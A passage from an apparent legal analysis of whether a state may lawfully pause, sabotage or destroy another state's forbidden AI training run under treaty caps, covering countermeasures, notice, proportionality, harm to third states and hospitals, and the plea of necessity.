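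Dias argues that it can. She thinks the word "induce" can include obtaining or securing compliance, and several governments used such language when they commented on the drafts. Countermeasures are coercive by nature, and she sees little difference between coercing a state directly and indirectly. The two are also hard to separate in practice. Seizing equipment that B is using to commit the breach, for example, both puts pressure on B and stops the breach. The Commission's own reports also treated direct and indirect measures as equivalent.

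The argument from language is the least convincing, because "secure" is the word that the WTO panel equated with enforcement. The practical argument is better, and some governments' examples support it. The Netherlands says that a state could shut down networks that another state is using for a cyberattack. Norway would allow an operation to disrupt another state's ability to interfere in an election, and Switzerland might allow a state to block the foreign computer system behind an incident. In all these examples, however, the wrongdoer is using the system against the injured state, whereas B's chips are not attacking anyone. A would have to argue that the same reasoning applies because the computation is itself the breach, and stopping the computation would end it.

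Dias still requires direct action to seek to induce compliance, so A would have a stronger legal case if it combined direct action with pressure on B to comply. It could pause the run, tell B why, and promise to leave the data centre alone once B had ordered the company to stop. But if A secretly ruined the model and the developer blamed a technical fault, B would not know that A wanted it to act. The Chinese lawyers in Chen and colleagues' group similarly think that the wrongdoing state must be able to perceive an urgent countermeasure, since otherwise it has no reason to correct its conduct.

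A tribunal might also examine whether A's stated purpose was its real one. In 2007 arbitrators considered the same Mexican tax in a case brought by two food companies, Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle. They examined the facts and found that Mexico had not adopted the tax to induce the United States to comply, so it was not a valid countermeasure. A would face the same difficulty if its internal papers showed that it mainly wanted to hold back a commercial rival.

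### Can A destroy the model?

Countermeasures are temporary. Under Article 49(2), A may set aside its obligations to B only "for the time being", and under Article 49(3) it must act, "as far as possible", in a way that lets it resume them. The Commission modelled the second requirement on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must do nothing to prevent it from coming back into force.

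Read literally, Article 49(3) concerns only A's obligations, not the damage to B, so A could destroy every copy of the model and then go back to respecting B's sovereignty. But the Commission says in its commentary that states should choose measures with reversible effects if they can, and that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice also said that a countermeasure must be reversible because its purpose is to induce compliance. The Court did not apply this condition because it had already found Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube disproportionate.

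The words "as far as possible" allow A some measures that cannot be fully reversed. For example, if a state withholds advance notice of an activity as a countermeasure, it cannot usefully give that notice once the activity is over. Dias thinks that A must choose a reversible measure only if one is available and would be effective, and that it need not choose the most reversible of several. She notes that confiscating a state's assets may put more pressure on it than freezing them, but can also easily become punishment. Denmark admits that it is unclear what reversibility means for cyber operations.

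Pausing a run should satisfy even the Commission's broader reading, because the weights survive and the developer can resume if B turns out to be entitled to continue. Deleting the latest weights while leaving a recent checkpoint is nearly as easy to reverse. The developer cannot recover the lost computing time, but traditional countermeasures also cause losses that cannot be recovered, such as an airline's lost revenue when a government suspends its flights.

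Destroying every copy is much harder to justify. A could argue that B had no right to the model. Reparation can include restoring the situation that existed before the breach, when there was no forbidden model. On this argument, A would only be doing what B should have done.

B has two good replies. First, if the run was otherwise lawful, the treaty allowed the company to train up to the cap, so a checkpoint from that stage would be lawful property, and A would have destroyed it along with the rest. Second, if a pause would have been effective, A should have used that reversible option. A might still justify the destruction if pausing had failed, for example because the developer kept restarting the run, but it would have to show that no effective reversible measure was left.

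### What must A tell B before it acts?

To keep channels of communication open between the two states, Article 50(2) requires A to continue respecting the inviolability of B's diplomats, embassy and diplomatic archives. A may expel the diplomats, which is retorsion, but it may not break into the embassy's files as a countermeasure.

A must also follow any dispute settlement procedure that covers its dispute with B. If the AI treaty provides for arbitration, A cannot use B's earlier breach as a reason to refuse to take part. In a 1972 case between India and Pakistan, the International Court of Justice reasoned that one purpose of a clause giving a court jurisdiction may be to let the court test a state's claim that it has the right to suspend the treaty.

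Article 52 also requires A to demand that B stop the breach and make reparation, notify B that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. The Commission does not require a fixed interval between the demand and the notice, so A may send both at once. According to Chen and colleagues, A need not say which countermeasure it plans to take. It could therefore give proper notice without revealing that the countermeasure is a cyber operation.

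In urgent cases, Article 52(2) lets A skip the notice and the offer when necessary to preserve its rights, including the right to take countermeasures. The Commission was thinking of a state that empties its foreign bank accounts before anyone can freeze them. An AI developer might copy the weights to another site as soon as it learned what A intended. The Commission's examples of urgent measures are temporary, such as a short freeze on assets, so the exception suits a pause better than the destruction of a model.

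The exception does not cover the demand. In support, Dias cites Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who led the Commission's study of the subject in 1992 and found that states had nearly always made a demand before taking countermeasures, even in urgent cases. When they had not, the two sides were usually already in an open dispute, so a further demand was unnecessary. Dias adds that a demand needs no special form. A public condemnation or an earlier UN resolution may be enough if it covers the breach, and in an urgent case A could act immediately after making the demand.

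She counts five states that would sometimes waive even the demand: Costa Rica, Italy, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table compares some of the main views.

| Who holds the view | Must A first demand that B comply? | Must A give notice of countermeasures first? |
|---|---|---|
| International Law Commission | Yes | Yes, unless the case is urgent |
| Czech Republic | Yes | Yes, unless the case is urgent |
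| Italy and Switzerland | Yes, unless A must act immediately | Yes, unless A must act immediately |
| Costa Rica | Yes, unless this would defeat the purpose | Yes, unless this would defeat the purpose |
| United Kingdom | Not if this would expose sensitive capabilities | Not if this would expose sensitive capabilities |
| European lawyers in Chen's group | Yes | Yes, unless this would defeat the purpose; A must then tell B afterwards |
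| Chinese lawyers in Chen's group | Yes | Yes, unless the case is urgent; A must then tell B at the time or promptly afterwards |

The two groups of lawyers also disagree about negotiation. The European lawyers would let A skip the offer to negotiate in an urgent case. The Chinese lawyers would require A to try to settle the dispute first in every case, although an attempt to negotiate would be enough.

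### May A keep its operation secret?

Britain has made the strongest claim to secrecy. In 2018 its attorney general said that it was not always obliged to give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, because the law could not require it to expose highly sensitive capabilities. That claim would not have covered A's case, since a training run is not an intrusion. But in 2021 the British government extended the claim to any countermeasure that itself depends on covert cyber capabilities, and said that first demanding compliance from the violator could be unnecessary too. It added that acting without notice must be necessary and proportionate to the aim of inducing compliance.

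Other governments hold similar views on notice. Norway would not require notice that might reveal sensitive methods or make the countermeasure ineffective. Israel says there is no absolute duty to announce a cyber countermeasure in advance, because the announcement may let the other side thwart it. Canada is more cautious and wants state practice to define the requirement further.

These are good reasons for A to conceal how it will act, but weaker reasons to stay silent. A can demand that B stop the run without mentioning any cyber capability. The demand reveals that A knows about the run, which could expose an informant or prompt the developer to move the weights. But it gives B a chance to correct a mistaken accusation.

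Dias proposes a compromise under which A could postpone notice and negotiation, even in a case that was not urgent, if they would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure and the two states could still settle the dispute peacefully afterwards. A would still have to make the demand. This would let A conceal its methods while giving B at least one chance to stop the run on its own. The proposal goes beyond the text of Article 52, so A would run some legal risk by relying on it.

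### When must A stop?

Under Article 53, A must end its countermeasures as soon as B has met its obligations. If B halts the run but refuses to make reparation, A may in principle continue. The WTO's Appellate Body likewise held in 2008, in a dispute about hormones in beef, that countermeasures may last until the responsible state has fully complied. Denmark takes a narrower position and allows countermeasures only while the unlawful conduct continues.

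The difference would matter if the run finished before A could act. A cap on training forbids the run but may not forbid keeping the model, so the breach would probably end with the run. The Commission would still let A take countermeasures to obtain reparation, because otherwise a state could escape them by completing its breach. For example, A might withhold payments until B had the model deleted. But A could no longer justify disabling the data centre as a way to stop the run, and Dias considers a countermeasure unlawful if it cannot achieve its aim.

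Under Article 52(3), A must also suspend its countermeasures if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. B therefore cannot force a suspension by suing while the run continues. The rule exists because A can ask the court for a provisional order, which would serve much the same purpose as a countermeasure.

The tribunal must also be ready to hear the case. If the treaty provides for a new panel of arbitrators for each dispute, the case is not pending until someone has appointed them, which could take longer than the run. A complaint to the Security Council does not count as a pending case, because the Council is a political body. If B ignores an order from the tribunal or otherwise acts in bad faith, Article 52(4) lets A resume its countermeasures.

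### Can A meet these conditions in time?

The answer depends mainly on how many chips the company has and how far it intends to exceed the cap. The chip speed used earlier, about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, is that of an H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum of 9.9 × 10^14. At that speed, 100,000 chips reach the cap in

10^24 / (100,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours.

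For comparison, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give a party 36 hours to acknowledge a request, five days to clarify the matter and 24 hours to give inspectors access. If these periods ran one after another, they would take seven and a half days. The table optimistically assumes that A makes its request the moment the run begins.

| Chips | Time to reach the cap | Size of the run after 7.5 days | Time to reach 100 times the cap |
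|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 26 times the cap | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.6 times the cap | 292 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | A quarter of the cap | 8 years |

If the company used 1,000 chips, inspectors could arrive three weeks before it could pass the cap. If it used 100,000, it would pass the cap long before B had to acknowledge the request. By the time the inspectors arrived, the run would have used more computing than Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used.

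General international law imposes no such waiting periods. If the treaty in the running example has no procedure, A can send its demand, notice and offer to negotiate in a single message. Gathering enough proof and giving B a fair chance to respond take longer. B's officials may need a day to find the right data centre and order the company to stop, and in that day 100,000 chips would perform more than three times the operations the cap allows.

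This makes small violations on large clusters almost impossible to stop with lawful countermeasures. A run at twice the cap on 100,000 chips would be in breach for only seven hours. A run at a hundred times the cap would pass it on the first day and stay in breach for about four weeks. A could spend the first week on evidence and procedure and still intervene with three-quarters of the run left. The conditions are easier to meet for larger violations, which are also likely to worry A more.

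Crossing the cap of 10^24 operations would not by itself make A's countermeasure urgent, because a run can cross it without producing a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they chose a low cap for that reason. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took roughly four and five times as many operations as the cap would allow. A could still call its countermeasure urgent if the developer was about to copy the weights out of reach.

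B might also build a dangerous system without breaching the agreement. Developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a run below the cap might one day produce such a system. If B had reported that run properly, A would have no breach to respond to. The exception for urgent cases would not help A, because it removes only the need for notice. A would have to rely on the plea of necessity instead.

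## How much sabotage would be proportionate?

State A's countermeasure is itself unlawful if it is too harsh, even if it has a proper purpose and follows a proper demand. Under Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. Rule 23 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the same requirement to cyber operations. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, the rights in question include both State A's and State B's, and the position of other states may also count.

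The response need not resemble the breach. Michael Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, gives the example of a navy that repeatedly violates another state's territorial sea. The injured state could respond against assets of the violator's interior ministry, which played no part in the violations. A response in kind is usually easier to defend, but under an AI treaty the exact equivalent would be for the injured state to exceed the cap too. Even identical measures can do unequal harm. The Chinese lawyers in Chen and colleagues' group point out that cutting off the internet harms a highly digital country far more than one that depends on it less.

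### How does the test differ from self-defence?

In self-defence, proportionality means using no more force than it takes to stop or prevent an armed attack. The defender may do more damage than the attacker did, if nothing less would work. Schmitt explains that a countermeasure is disproportionate if its harm is out of balance with the original wrong and the rights on each side.

Suppose B's breach costs A $10 million, and only a measure costing B $100 million would persuade B to stop. Under the self-defence standard, A could take that measure because nothing less would work. Under Article 51 on countermeasures, A would also have to show that the breach was serious enough to justify that much harm.

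Some governments would bring the two tests closer together. Dias reports that the United States, Ireland and Japan wanted the assessment to include what it takes to obtain compliance, and that the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts seem to agree. Tsagourias (2015) defends a similar view in *The Law Applicable to Countermeasures against Low-Intensity Cyber Operations*. He argues that changing the violator's behaviour may take more pressure than the injury alone would justify. If the response were limited to what the injury justifies, a violator could decide that the violation was still worthwhile.

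The objection is that this would let A do more harm the longer B held out. The International Law Commission rejected the idea, and its commentary treats proportionality as a limit even on measures that are necessary to obtain compliance. Dias agrees, and warns that the idea could legitimise punishment and escalation. Denmark says that countermeasures may not go beyond what is necessary to end the illegal conduct. A would be safest if it observed this limit as well as proportionality.

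Tsagourias also draws on Enzo Cannizzaro, an Italian legal scholar who would judge a countermeasure by its function. One function is "executive", meaning that the injured state secures for itself the benefit it was owed under the broken obligation. Stopping a forbidden run fits this description well because A would get what B promised, but damaging anything other than the run would not fit it.

### What have courts and arbitrators decided?

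The oldest leading case began in 1914 at Naulilaa, a Portuguese fort in Angola. Portuguese troops killed three members of a German delegation after misunderstandings, some caused by poor translation, according to Quimbee's case brief *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)*. German colonial troops then attacked six Portuguese border forts, according to the abstract of *L'affaire Naulilaa entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne, 1914-1933* (2013). In 1928 arbitrators held the attacks excessive, saying that a reprisal "out of all proportion" to the offence was unlawful even if the law did not require the two to match approximately. Today such attacks would be unlawful as countermeasures at any scale, because they involve the use of force.

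The *Air Service Agreement* arbitration of 1978 shows that a response can be harsher than the wrong and still be lawful. Pan American Airlines had announced flights from the American west coast to Paris on which passengers would change to a smaller aircraft in London. According to IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), France objected that its aviation agreement with the United States did not allow the change. After France blocked the service, the United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, a measure that carried more economic harm than Pan American had suffered.

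The arbitrators upheld the American response. They looked beyond the airlines' losses because the dispute also involved a question of principle. The United States had built its air transport policy on similar agreements with many other countries. In that context, its measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". The arbitrators admitted that their assessment was very approximate, and one of the three, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about the result.

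A could argue similarly that B's run threatens the whole system of limits and not just A's interests. But the Commission feared that the arbitrators' test, which ruled out only clearly disproportionate countermeasures, left too much room for abuse, so it later worded Article 51 to require that countermeasures be commensurate.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately to a treaty breach by Hungary. Hungary had abandoned its share of a joint dam project, which the Court agreed was unjustified, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the Danube's flow along the stretch concerned. The Court based its finding on the kind of right Hungary lost rather than on a comparison of each side's losses. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share, with continuing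 effects on the ecology of the river's banks.

The Chinese lawyers in Chen's group complain that the Court's criteria remain unclear in practice. But the judgment shows that a violator keeps its other rights, so B's forbidden run would not, for example, entitle A to deprive B's population of essential services. The analogy is loose, because international law gives states no right to share a data centre comparable to their right to share a river.

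Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, the food companies that challenged Mexico's tax on soft drinks, also won on proportionality. The arbitrators found that Mexico could have sought American compliance through measures that did not impair the protection it owed to foreign investors. This comes close to requiring the least harmful measure, although Dias would keep necessity separate from proportionality. If A could pause only the forbidden run, the award would make it hard to defend shutting down a whole building where other companies also have work running.

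### What is the injury before anything goes wrong?

B's run may damage nothing outside the data centre. Both groups of lawyers in Chen's study agree that a state may take countermeasures without having suffered physical damage. But the European lawyers note that the lack of physical damage may affect what is proportionate, and the Chinese lawyers warn that acting before any damage occurs could lead to conflict.

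A can still point to real losses. It has held back its own companies in return for a promise that B did not keep. It can no longer trust B's reports, so it must spend more on monitoring. It also faces a danger that the parties made the treaty to avoid. Nobody can reliably quantify that danger, so A's case would depend heavily on what the Commission calls qualitative factors, such as the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects.

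The injury may also build up over several breaches. Tsagourias argues that a state facing repeated minor cyber operations may respond in proportion to their combined effect. By the same reasoning, if B had allowed five small forbidden runs, A could answer all five with one stronger measure.

### Does the risk of catastrophe justify a harsher response?

A would probably argue that a treaty against catastrophic AI protects the most important interest there is, so any serious breach is extremely grave. If A's experts think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will cause a million deaths, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and one company's financial loss looks trivial by comparison.

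But such a calculation can support almost any response. If B's experts put the chance at 1 in 10 million, the average falls to a tenth of a death. If A then says that the model could kill all 8 billion people, even B's probability gives an average of 800 deaths. Neither government could prove its figures, and the one that predicted greater harm would claim more freedom to act.

The treaty partly solves this problem. B accepted that runs above the cap were dangerous enough to forbid, so it can hardly call them harmless. But B did not accept that every such run was dangerous enough to justify severe sabotage, especially if the parties set a low cap as a precaution. A would do better to rely on facts that a tribunal could check, such as how far the run exceeded the cap, whether B concealed it, and what tests of the model showed.

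A first assesses proportionality itself, and a tribunal may review that assessment later. Dias says the tribunal should consider the circumstances A faced when it acted. Sabotage based on a reasonable judgement of the danger would therefore not become disproportionate just because the model later proved harmless. This is more forgiving than the rule on whether B committed a breach, under which an honest mistake by A is no excuse.

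The gravity of B's violation affects only how much harm A may do to B. However great the danger, A must still meet its duties to other states and respect the human-rights limits in Article 50.

### What if the sabotage harms State D?

Under Article 49, a countermeasure excuses A only for breaking obligations it owes to B. Rule 25 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* likewise prohibits countermeasures that violate obligations owed to third states or other parties. Arbitrators applied this principle in the *Cysne* case of 1930. During the First World War, Germany had responded to alleged British violations by expanding its list of forbidden cargo, and a German submarine then sank a neutral Portuguese ship carrying such cargo. The arbitrators held that Britain's conduct did not excuse Germany for harming Portugal.

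A can harm D's interests without violating its rights. If A suspends trade with B and a supplier in D goes bankrupt, A has normally not violated D's rights. The same is probably true if shops in D rent computers in B's data centre and lose sales when it goes offline. But if A's malicious code spreads to computers in D and disables them, A may violate D's sovereignty. D could then demand reparation and take countermeasures of its own.

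Effects that were unforeseeable or very remote might not count as A's breach. A could seldom rely on this, because malicious code is well known to spread beyond its target. Dias therefore calls for extra precaution in planning cyber countermeasures. The European lawyers in Chen's group are inclined to count side effects on third parties when judging proportionality, even if those effects violate no rights. Their Chinese colleagues think A should prioritize measures with little incidental impact on other states, or take steps to reduce that impact.

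### What protects patients and other civilians?

Under Article 50(1)(b), countermeasures may not affect obligations to protect "fundamental human rights", but the Commission did not define the term. The European lawyers include rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency and rights necessary for survival. The Chinese lawyers emphasise life, liberty and security. Neither group thinks internet access currently qualifies, so A would not breach Article 50 merely by taking a website offline.

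Hospitals are different because an outage can harm patients without damaging any equipment. When criminals attacked Costa Rica's public computer systems in 2022, doctors could not open medical records and treatment was delayed. If A caused a similar outage and patients died, A might be responsible for violating their right to life.

A might reply that its human-rights treaties protect only people within its jurisdiction. Lawyers disagree about whether that includes people abroad who are affected by a remote operation. But the argument fits badly with the purpose of Article 50, because one of the Commission's concerns was economic blockades that hurt vulnerable people in the target state, who are nearly always outside the territory of the state imposing the blockade.

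### A hypothetical data centre in State B

Suppose a data centre in B has 120,000 chips. A company uses 100,000 of them for a forbidden 30-day run that will reach about a hundred times the cap. The other 20,000 serve hospitals in B and businesses in D. After ten days, A has good evidence of the run and has demanded that B stop it, but B has refused. The table compares three results, using the earlier rental price of $3 per chip-hour and assuming that no machine breaks.

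| Result of A's operation | Computing lost | Harm to others | Is it proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run stops for ten days | $72 million | None, if A can isolate the run | Probably |
| The company loses every copy of the model | $72 million | None, if A can isolate the model | Doubtful, unless a halt has failed |
| The whole site goes out of service for good | $86 million every ten days | Hospitals and D's businesses lose their services | Almost certainly not |

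The first two results cost the company the same amount, because ten days of idle chips are worth as much as the ten days of work already in the model, but after a halt the company still has the model and can continue if A turns out to be wrong. Losing every copy would also destroy about $2 million of work the company did below the cap, and the *Archer Daniels Midland* award would count against A if a halt could have achieved the same aim.

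Disabling the whole site takes away only a fifth more computing for each ten days, yet it is much harder to justify because most of the additional harm falls on patients and on businesses in D, who had no part in the breach. If A did this by wrecking the chips, it would also be using force, and proportionality could not make that lawful.

The answer changes if B's breach is smaller. Suppose the company had miscounted and exceeded the cap by 2 per cent, using about $40,000 of forbidden computing. Idling its 100,000 chips for ten days would still cost $72 million, far too much for an honest error of that size.

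Even for the ten-day halt, A would need to know how the data centre is set up. The hospital systems might share a network or cooling equipment with the training run, so sabotaging the run could disable them too. If A cannot rule this out, it should choose a measure that leaves the data centre alone, such as freezing the assets of B's government.

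## Can the plea of necessity excuse sabotage?

State A cannot use countermeasures against State D, which never joined the treaty, or against a dangerous run in State B that stays below the cap. The plea of necessity might help in both cases because it does not require a breach. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* adds that A need not attribute the danger to any state, so A could act against a private group in D that the government neither supports nor controls.

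For these reasons, *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) argues that necessity is often a more defensible basis for answering serious cyber operations than self-defence or countermeasures. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) warns more strongly of abuse, because the state that suffers the response may have done nothing wrong. In 1998, while the International Law Commission was still drafting its articles, Britain objected that the plea would be "open to very serious abuse".

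Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may not invoke necessity unless its act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation or of the international community. The plea also fails if the obligation excludes it or if the state contributed to the situation. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice accepted necessity as part of customary law, but said that a state must meet all the conditions and is not the sole judge of whether it has.

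Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* differs little in substance from Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, though its wording is more permissive. The rule says when a state *may* act, and mentions only the essential interest, the peril and the lack of other means. But Schaller points out that the *Manual*'s commentary adds the conditions on other states' interests and on the acting state's own contribution to the situation.

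### What counts as an essential interest?

An interest can be essential even if the state's survival does not depend on it. The International Court of Justice readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in the natural environment around the Danube. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests, and Germany counts protecting citizens from serious physical harm. The International Law Commission also allows a state to protect interests of the international community as a whole.

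A would easily meet this condition if it feared that D's model could cause mass deaths, but not if it wanted to protect its own companies' lead in AI. A shift in the military balance is a harder case. Arimatsu and Schmitt count national security among the interests that all states share, but if every such shift threatened an essential interest, A could plead necessity against almost any rival's weapons programme.

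### Is a possible catastrophe an imminent peril?

Hungary stopped work on its share of the Danube dams in 1989, arguing that the project endangered the region's wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. Both sides gave the International Court of Justice large amounts of scientific evidence. The Court found that Hungary had not shown that any peril was imminent in 1989, so it did not decide whose science was better. In a report that year, the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had said that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects, and that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction.

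The Court held that uncertainty, however serious, cannot on its own establish a peril. "Imminent" means immediate or near, which is far more than "possible". But a distant peril may still count as imminent once it is shown to be "certain and inevitable".

A government worried about AI would struggle to meet this test. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its cap low because of this kind of uncertainty. Such uncertainty is a sensible reason to sign a treaty, but as evidence of necessity it has the same weakness as the Hungarian academy's report. If A's own advisers say they cannot tell whether D's next model will be dangerous, A has not established a peril, only an apprehension of one.

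Suppose instead that A's experts put the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe at 1 in 10, while D's experts put it at 1 in 10,000. A could argue that a 1-in-10 chance of mass death is itself a peril. The International Court of Justice gives this some support, because it said that the word "peril" evokes risk, as distinct from actual damage. The International Law Commission also accepts that informed experts may disagree, and that some uncertainty does not rule out the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. But A would have to show that its figure rested on more than its experts' intuition. The catastrophe would also have to be close, because a harm with a 1-in-10 chance of happening in twenty years' time is not "certain and inevitable".

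Some lawyers would relax the requirement of imminence. Caroline Foster, whose work Schaller discusses, would interpret it more generously when the uncertainty is scientific than when it is about what a person will decide to do. The *Tallinn Manual* would let a state act when it is about to lose its last opportunity to prevent the harm. This would help A if D's developer was about to publish the model's weights, since nobody could recall them afterwards. Schaller objects that almost any state could claim it had to act early, and doubts the approach reflects customary law on necessity. The approach also solves only the problem of timing. In the *Manual*'s example, a state has reliable intelligence that a group is going to launch a seriously harmful operation, so it already knows that harm is coming.

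A's case would be much stronger with specific evidence. Suppose reliable tests of an early checkpoint show that the model breaks into power-grid controls whenever it has access to the internet, and the group in D plans to connect it next week. A tribunal could examine those tests without settling the wider debate about AI risk. If the tests later turned out to be flawed, A might still be able to plead necessity, because the Commission looks at the evidence reasonably available at the time.

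### Do sanctions or inspections defeat the plea?

Most pleas of necessity have failed the "only way" requirement. James Crawford of the International Law Commission wrote that "only" here means "only". *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) gives several examples. In 2004 the International Court of Justice was not convinced that building a barrier in the occupied Palestinian territory along the chosen route was the only means of protecting Israel. In 2007 an investment tribunal rejected Argentina's plea over its financial crisis, remarking that there are always many approaches to such events.

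A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it is more expensive or less convenient. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice thought Hungary could have protected Budapest by regularly putting gravel into the river or by purifying the water. Likewise, if A could protect its own power grid from D's model by disconnecting the control systems from the internet, the cost of doing so would not excuse sabotage in D.

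The alternatives also include cooperation with other states and international organisations. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought a state must accept another state's offer of lawful help, although a minority would consider only what the threatened state could do itself. Arimatsu and Schmitt say that A may not act without D's consent if D is willing and able to stop the private group itself.

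Sanctions and inspections therefore defeat the plea if they would work in time. If the run has three weeks left and D offers to admit inspectors tomorrow, A can hardly say that sabotage is the only way. A ban on chip exports may slow D's next project, but it does nothing about chips that are already running. D has no duty to admit inspectors, and if it refuses, A may have no lawful option that could prevent the harm. A has more alternatives against B, because a breach of the cap would also let A use countermeasures such as freezing government assets.

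The legal scholars Paddeu and Waibel, whose criticism Lahmann reports, argue that tribunals judge these choices with too much hindsight. After a crisis, a judge can nearly always think of something else the government might have done. In response, Lahmann proposes that governments prepare plans that begin with the least intrusive measures, and that judges give a state the benefit of the doubt if it followed its plan openly. He would also normally require the threatened state to notify the state where the danger originates, unless this would be futile or counterproductive. A's plan might begin with a private warning to D and an offer of technical help, and allow A to interrupt the run only if those failed.

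Sabotage may also fail to remove the danger. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a LessWrong post, models the destruction of computing hardware and estimates that even extensive attacks would delay American or Chinese progress by roughly one to five years. Pausing a single run would achieve much less. There is no agreed threshold for how likely a measure must be to succeed, but Arimatsu and Schmitt think that "some" prospect is too little and would ask what a reasonable state would do. A delay might be enough if A could use it to secure its power grid or negotiate with D. If the developer could simply restart the run the next morning, it would be hard to argue that the sabotage had safeguarded anything.

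### How much harm may A do to D?

A's operation must not seriously impair an essential interest of D, of any other state to which A owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The International Law Commission describes this condition as a comparison in which A's interest must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment. But Arimatsu and Schmitt treat it as a fixed limit, under which A may not seriously impair an essential interest of D even if the danger to A is far greater.

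The difference would matter if A could stop a catastrophic model only by shutting down a data centre that ran D's hospitals. A could argue on the Commission's reading that a million lives at home outweighed a smaller number in D, but the plea would fail on Arimatsu and Schmitt's reading. The text of Article 25 supports the stricter view, because it forbids serious impairment without mentioning any comparison. The stricter view also protects D's patients, who did nothing to create the danger.

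Schaller doubts that this condition is part of customary law, because states in the older cases did not weigh each other's interests and the idea seems to come from domestic criminal law. But the International Court of Justice listed it among the conditions that it said "reflect customary international law", so A would be unwise to ignore it.

Pausing one commercial run for a few days would probably meet the condition on either reading, but crippling D's whole AI industry might not, particularly if D's government depended on AI for defence or public services.

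### Can a state that is racing plead necessity?

A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, provided its contribution was substantial and not incidental or peripheral. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice said that Hungary would have failed this test too. Hungary had signed the dam treaty in 1977 after many scientific studies, asked to slow the work down in 1983, asked to speed it up in 1989, and suspended the work three months later.

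If A's companies are training similar models, D will say that A helped to create the race. A could reply that its own projects did not build D's model, and that by this logic no country with an AI industry could plead necessity. The best answer probably depends on how closely A's conduct is connected to the particular danger. Having an AI industry seems peripheral. Selling D the chips for the training run, or guarding model weights so poorly that the group in D stole them, looks much more substantial. So does racing D openly while knowing D was cutting back its safety tests to keep up.

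Lahmann reports that Paddeu and Waibel would also require some fault, such as negligence, and that investment tribunals are divided on the point. The *Tallinn Manual* says that a mere failure to protect computer systems does not bar the plea. Lahmann thinks a state's security practices should count as one factor, because governments have repeatedly agreed that they should protect their critical systems. If A had kept to the cap while D built ever larger models, A would have a good answer to this objection.

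### Does a treaty exclude necessity?

An obligation may exclude the plea explicitly or by implication. The International Law Commission gives the example of humanitarian treaties written for emergencies, which would mean little if an emergency excused a breach. If an AI treaty barred interference with runs below the cap, B could argue that the parties had already decided how much danger to accept.

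Canada and Spain had a similar argument in 1995, after Canada seized a Spanish fishing boat, the *Estai*, on the high seas. Canada said it had to act to stop overfishing of Greenland halibut. Spain replied that conservation concerns could not justify the seizure, because it violated a fisheries convention that Canada had joined. The International Court of Justice never ruled on the merits because it had no jurisdiction.

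B's argument is strong if A knew about the danger when it signed. It is weaker if developers later found a way to build a far more dangerous model within the cap, since the parties could not have accepted a risk they did not foresee. The parties could avoid the argument by including an emergency procedure for such runs in the treaty, and A would then have to use that procedure if it was fast enough. D could not rely on any of this, because A made no such promise to D.

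### Which states accept the plea for cyber operations?

The CCDCOE quotes eight states that accept necessity in this context. Japan and Switzerland largely refer to the general rules, while the other six give more detail.

| State | What it accepts | What it cautions |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic (2024) | The damage need not be physical, and its total need not be known | The available evidence must clearly establish the peril |
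| France (2019) | A state may respond to a cyberattack that is less than an armed attack | The response must stay peaceful and not seriously harm the other state's vital interests |
| Germany (2021) | A state may act before it knows who is responsible | It should keep trying to find out, and not be quick to call an interest essential |
| Netherlands (2019) | A state may use offensive cyber capabilities against another state | The harm must be imminent, objectively verifiable and more than an inconvenience |
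| Norway (2021) | A state may disrupt a hostile operation that uses a third country's infrastructure | It may set aside only obligations of lesser weight or urgency, and only temporarily |
| Sweden (2022) | The plea applies in cyberspace | It will rarely be available |

ComplexDiscovery lists a "narrow plea of necessity" among the responses NATO members recognise, but also notes that a state's silence on an issue does not mean it agrees. As of 2017, Schaller knew of no state that had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident.

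These governments were mainly thinking of attacks on their own networks, and a training run in D is not an attack. Norway's position and Rule 26 both cover perils "whether cyber in nature or not", so A could argue that the source of the danger doesn't matter, but it would be the first state to test the plea against an AI project.

### Can necessity ever excuse force?

The *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts disagreed about whether necessity can justify the use of force. Some thought that only self-defence or Security Council authorisation could. The others would allow force in limited circumstances, because a state might otherwise have no lawful response to a grave cyber operation that was not an armed attack or that it could not attribute.

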